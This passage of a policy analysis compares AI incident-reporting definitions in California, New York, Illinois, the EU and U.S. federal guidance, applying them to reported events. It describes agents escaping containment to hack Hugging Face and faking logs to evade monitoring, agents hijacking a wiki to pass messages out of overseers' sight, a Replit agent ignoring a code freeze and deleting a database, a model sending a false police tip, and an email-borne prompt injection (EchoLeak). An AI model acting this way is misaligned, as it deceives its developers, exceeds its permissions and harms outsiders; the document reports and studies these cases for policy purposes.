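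A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

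The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
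- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD's definition lists similar harms but doesn't require them to be serious or irreversible.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | January 1, 2027 |
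| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Fischer and Presta describe the Illinois law and call the three state definitions essentially the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's 24-hour rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets firmer deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

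The state reports will be of limited use for checking a vendor's taxonomy. The public can't obtain California's reports through records requests, and lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). California must publish an annual summary from 2027, with the details anonymized and combined, and New York must begin its own reports in 2028. According to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The form has no required field for the cause, so unless officials add one, the summaries may not show how many incidents were attacks and how many were accidents. New York's form has the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

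### Why California didn't require a report

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That answer is easy to defend for most of the definition. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the break-in doesn't meet the tests for stolen weights or loss of control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. If the catastrophe test requires harm on that scale, the break-in fails it too.

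The deception test is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require injury. Agents that fake their own logs seem to be deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. The exemption for evaluations looks too narrow to cover the case, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not trying to elicit deception. The remaining issue is whether the agents' behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and people could reasonably disagree about that. METR's report came out about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs when he testified.

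Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A high threshold makes compliance hard to check, because a state that receives no reports can't easily tell whether companies had nothing to report or interpreted the law narrowly.

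State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the break-in they have called for a stronger SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the break-in, even though the reporting law didn't apply to it.

### Who wanted a narrower definition

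The best evidence of influence is in the legislature's documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". An undated press release from Wiener's office, issued after mid-June 2025, had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would report. In the final text, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. The press release shows what Wiener's office expected the law to do, but press releases are less precise than statutes, so it doesn't prove that the earlier wording would have covered the Hugging Face case.

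It is harder to say which opponent asked for the change. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In the part of their joint letter published by the California Legislature (2025), these three groups object to the 15-day deadline, the fines and the risk to trade secrets. They don't ask there for incidents to require harm, but they thank lawmakers for earlier improvements and refer to a letter from July. California's lobbying disclosures don't show who asked for the change either, because they list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not the wording it wanted.

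The opponents also didn't get everything they wanted. The three associations argued that the law should cover small companies with dangerous models, but lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic supported SB 53, including its 15-day reporting rule. It wrote in a letter that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic and would bind its competitors, so its support was consistent with its commercial interest. But nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic asked for a narrower definition. Lawmakers may have had their own practical reason to narrow the bill, since Newsom had vetoed the previous one.

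California's wording then spread. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's law replaced its whole text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its text from California and kept several of the original provisions. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline stayed stricter than California's 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Opponents in California therefore helped shape a definition that became law in New York. Their influence on the reporting threshold is documented, but this doesn't show that a company asked Hochul to copy it. For Illinois, the only evidence is that the definitions are nearly the same.

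### Where the European investigation stands

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information because it judged their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

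Such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in, partly because the harm may not have been serious enough. The OECD's automated monitor labelled the event an incident, saying it disrupted critical infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). That term is a stretch for a site for sharing models, and the AI Act also requires the disruption to be irreversible. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

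The other difficulty is that the break-in happened during a test. Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to models already on it. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. Developers already have reason to run their riskiest tests on unreleased models, and if the duty to report depends on which model was chiefly responsible, they could avoid it by doing so.

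OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In that case, OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report on a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. The Next Web reported that it had, while Euractiv reported that it had not.

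Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for supplying incomplete information. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### A federal definition without the attacker

In October 2026, the U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA took a different approach from the states when they defined a "control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or keep people in charge. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the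 company.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The new definition therefore leaves out failures that involve an adversary, which are the only kind that ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy cover.

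Federal policy still applies to attacks through its existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unauthorized threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company without being told to. A control incident can also have nothing to do with hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorized payments and unauthorized messages to outsiders.

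The definition covers embarrassing failures that SB 53 leaves out, so it does little to help agent developers. It fills a gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had raised with NIST, though after a summer of break-ins the agencies had little need for a company to point it out. The definition is not evidence that security vendors steer official categories toward the attacks their products block.

Some cases will be difficult to classify. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from other agents. Those other agents weren't the operator, and they probably weren't "adversarial" in the sense the agencies meant, so the actions should count as uninstructed. It would be harder to classify the actions of an agent that came across a stranger's joke online about deleting files and then deleted some. The developer would look better if the joke counted as a prompt injection,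 because it could then blame an attacker. Investigators would need the agent's logs to decide. The agencies also don't define "significant", and they leave severity scores for future work.

The practices are voluntary for now. Their reporting stage covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Hoefer writes that the guidance sets up channels for sending information about incidents and near misses to all three agencies. Separately, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports.

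The federal definition could still gain legal force through California. SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. Developers may then choose to follow that document instead, but a developer that makes this choice and doesn't comply violates state law. The October guidance would probably need firm deadlines to qualify.

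### Four events and five tests

The table applies five definitions to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's visa forms, Replit's deleted database and EchoLeak, the flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email. A question mark means reasonable people could disagree. The table applies each definition whether or not the law was in force at the time.

| Event | OWASP's agent list | OECD definition | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal control incident |
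|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rogue Agents (?) | Yes (?) | No, according to the state (?) | Disputed (?) | Yes |
| Visa forms | Tool Misuse or Rogue Agents (?) | No (?) | No | No (?) | Yes (?) |
| Replit | Rogue Agents | Yes (?) | No | No (?) | Yes (?) |
| EchoLeak | Agent Goal Hijack | No | No | No (?) | No |

OWASP's leaders supplied the answer for Replit, and the OECD's monitor supplied answers for Replit and Hugging Face. The monitor's labels don't represent the OECD's official views, so they still have question marks. Lemkin recovered the data, and Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure. EchoLeak caused no known harm, so it doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

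Whether the visa forms and Replit cases count as incidents under the federal definition depends on a few words. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident, though one could argue that 20 incomplete forms weren't "significant". In the Replit case, the agent ignored an explicit limit, Lemkin's code freeze. But the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and whether a customer like Lemkin counts as the operator is debatable.

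To count as an incident under the AI Act, Replit's case would have to involve "serious" harm to property, which is doubtful because the data was recovered. Article 55 also binds only the companies that develop powerful models, not every company that builds a tool on one. SB 53 has the same limitation, and its deception test covers lies to the developer but not to a customer who asks about a rollback.

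OWASP's list covers all four events because it sorts failures by type and sets no minimum level of harm, while the laws cover only failures that do enough damage. A company could therefore truthfully tell its customers that it tracks all of these failures and tell California that it has nothing to report. The harm threshold matters more in these laws than vendors' categories do, and agent developers have the most to gain from where it is set.

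The Replit case is the only one of the four in which an ordinary customer lost work, though only temporarily, and none of the laws clearly covers it. The gap in the state laws is deliberate, since they are about catastrophes. But accidents like Lemkin's made up nearly half of the damaging cases in Cyera's count, and governments that collect reports only on catastrophes will learn little about them.

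### Near misses and the objections to reporting them

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that the states and the EU require reports of near misses. It also recommends requiring reports of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would close the gap that Küsters describes in the AI Act. Kara wants independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan fixes, and regulators would check that developers made those fixes and that the rest of the industry learned from them.

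A near-miss rule could use the definition in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which describes a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. OpenAI's message board might have qualified as a near miss before any agent reached Hugging Face, unless the agents had already broken enough rules to make it a full incident. Either way, a report at that point could have prompted questions in time to prevent the break-in.

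One objection to requiring reports of near misses is cost. California expected SB 53 to cost its Office of Emergency Services perhaps a few million dollars a year, mostly for staff, according to estimates published by the Legislature. That law has a very high threshold, and near misses would require more reviewers. Companies would also need people to investigate events that did no damage. Developers that spend billions on training models seem able to afford this, but a rule that covered small firms would need to be simpler.

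Regulators could also receive more reports than they can use. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, told a hearing on cybersecurity reporting that CISA was already "deluged with information that's not helpful", according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. Banks have an interest in filing fewer such reports, but the problem is real. If every agent that found OpenAI's message board had counted as a separate near miss, the company would have had to file about 1,200 reports on one event. Regulators could avoid this by requiring one report per event.

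Liability is the hardest objection to answer. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Criminal charges look unlikely for now because the main U.S. anti-hacking law requires proof of intent, but a civil suit might not. A company that fears a lawsuit will write a vague report or decide that the event didn't qualify as an incident. The European Commission tells developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

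Kara's brief goes further and proposes piloting "safe harbors", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. However, a careless company could use a report to avoid liability. A sensible compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs and sue over the harm.

The three trade associations that wanted SB 53 amended also complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The final law addresses most of that complaint by letting developers amend a report later. OpenAI's experience in Australia is also a reason not to wait. According to Fischer and Presta, the company apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

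Even a well-designed rule depends on someone noticing the event. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing on the German wiki. Anthropic took until late September to detect that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they may not know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face knew within days that an agent had attacked it but could not tell whose it was.
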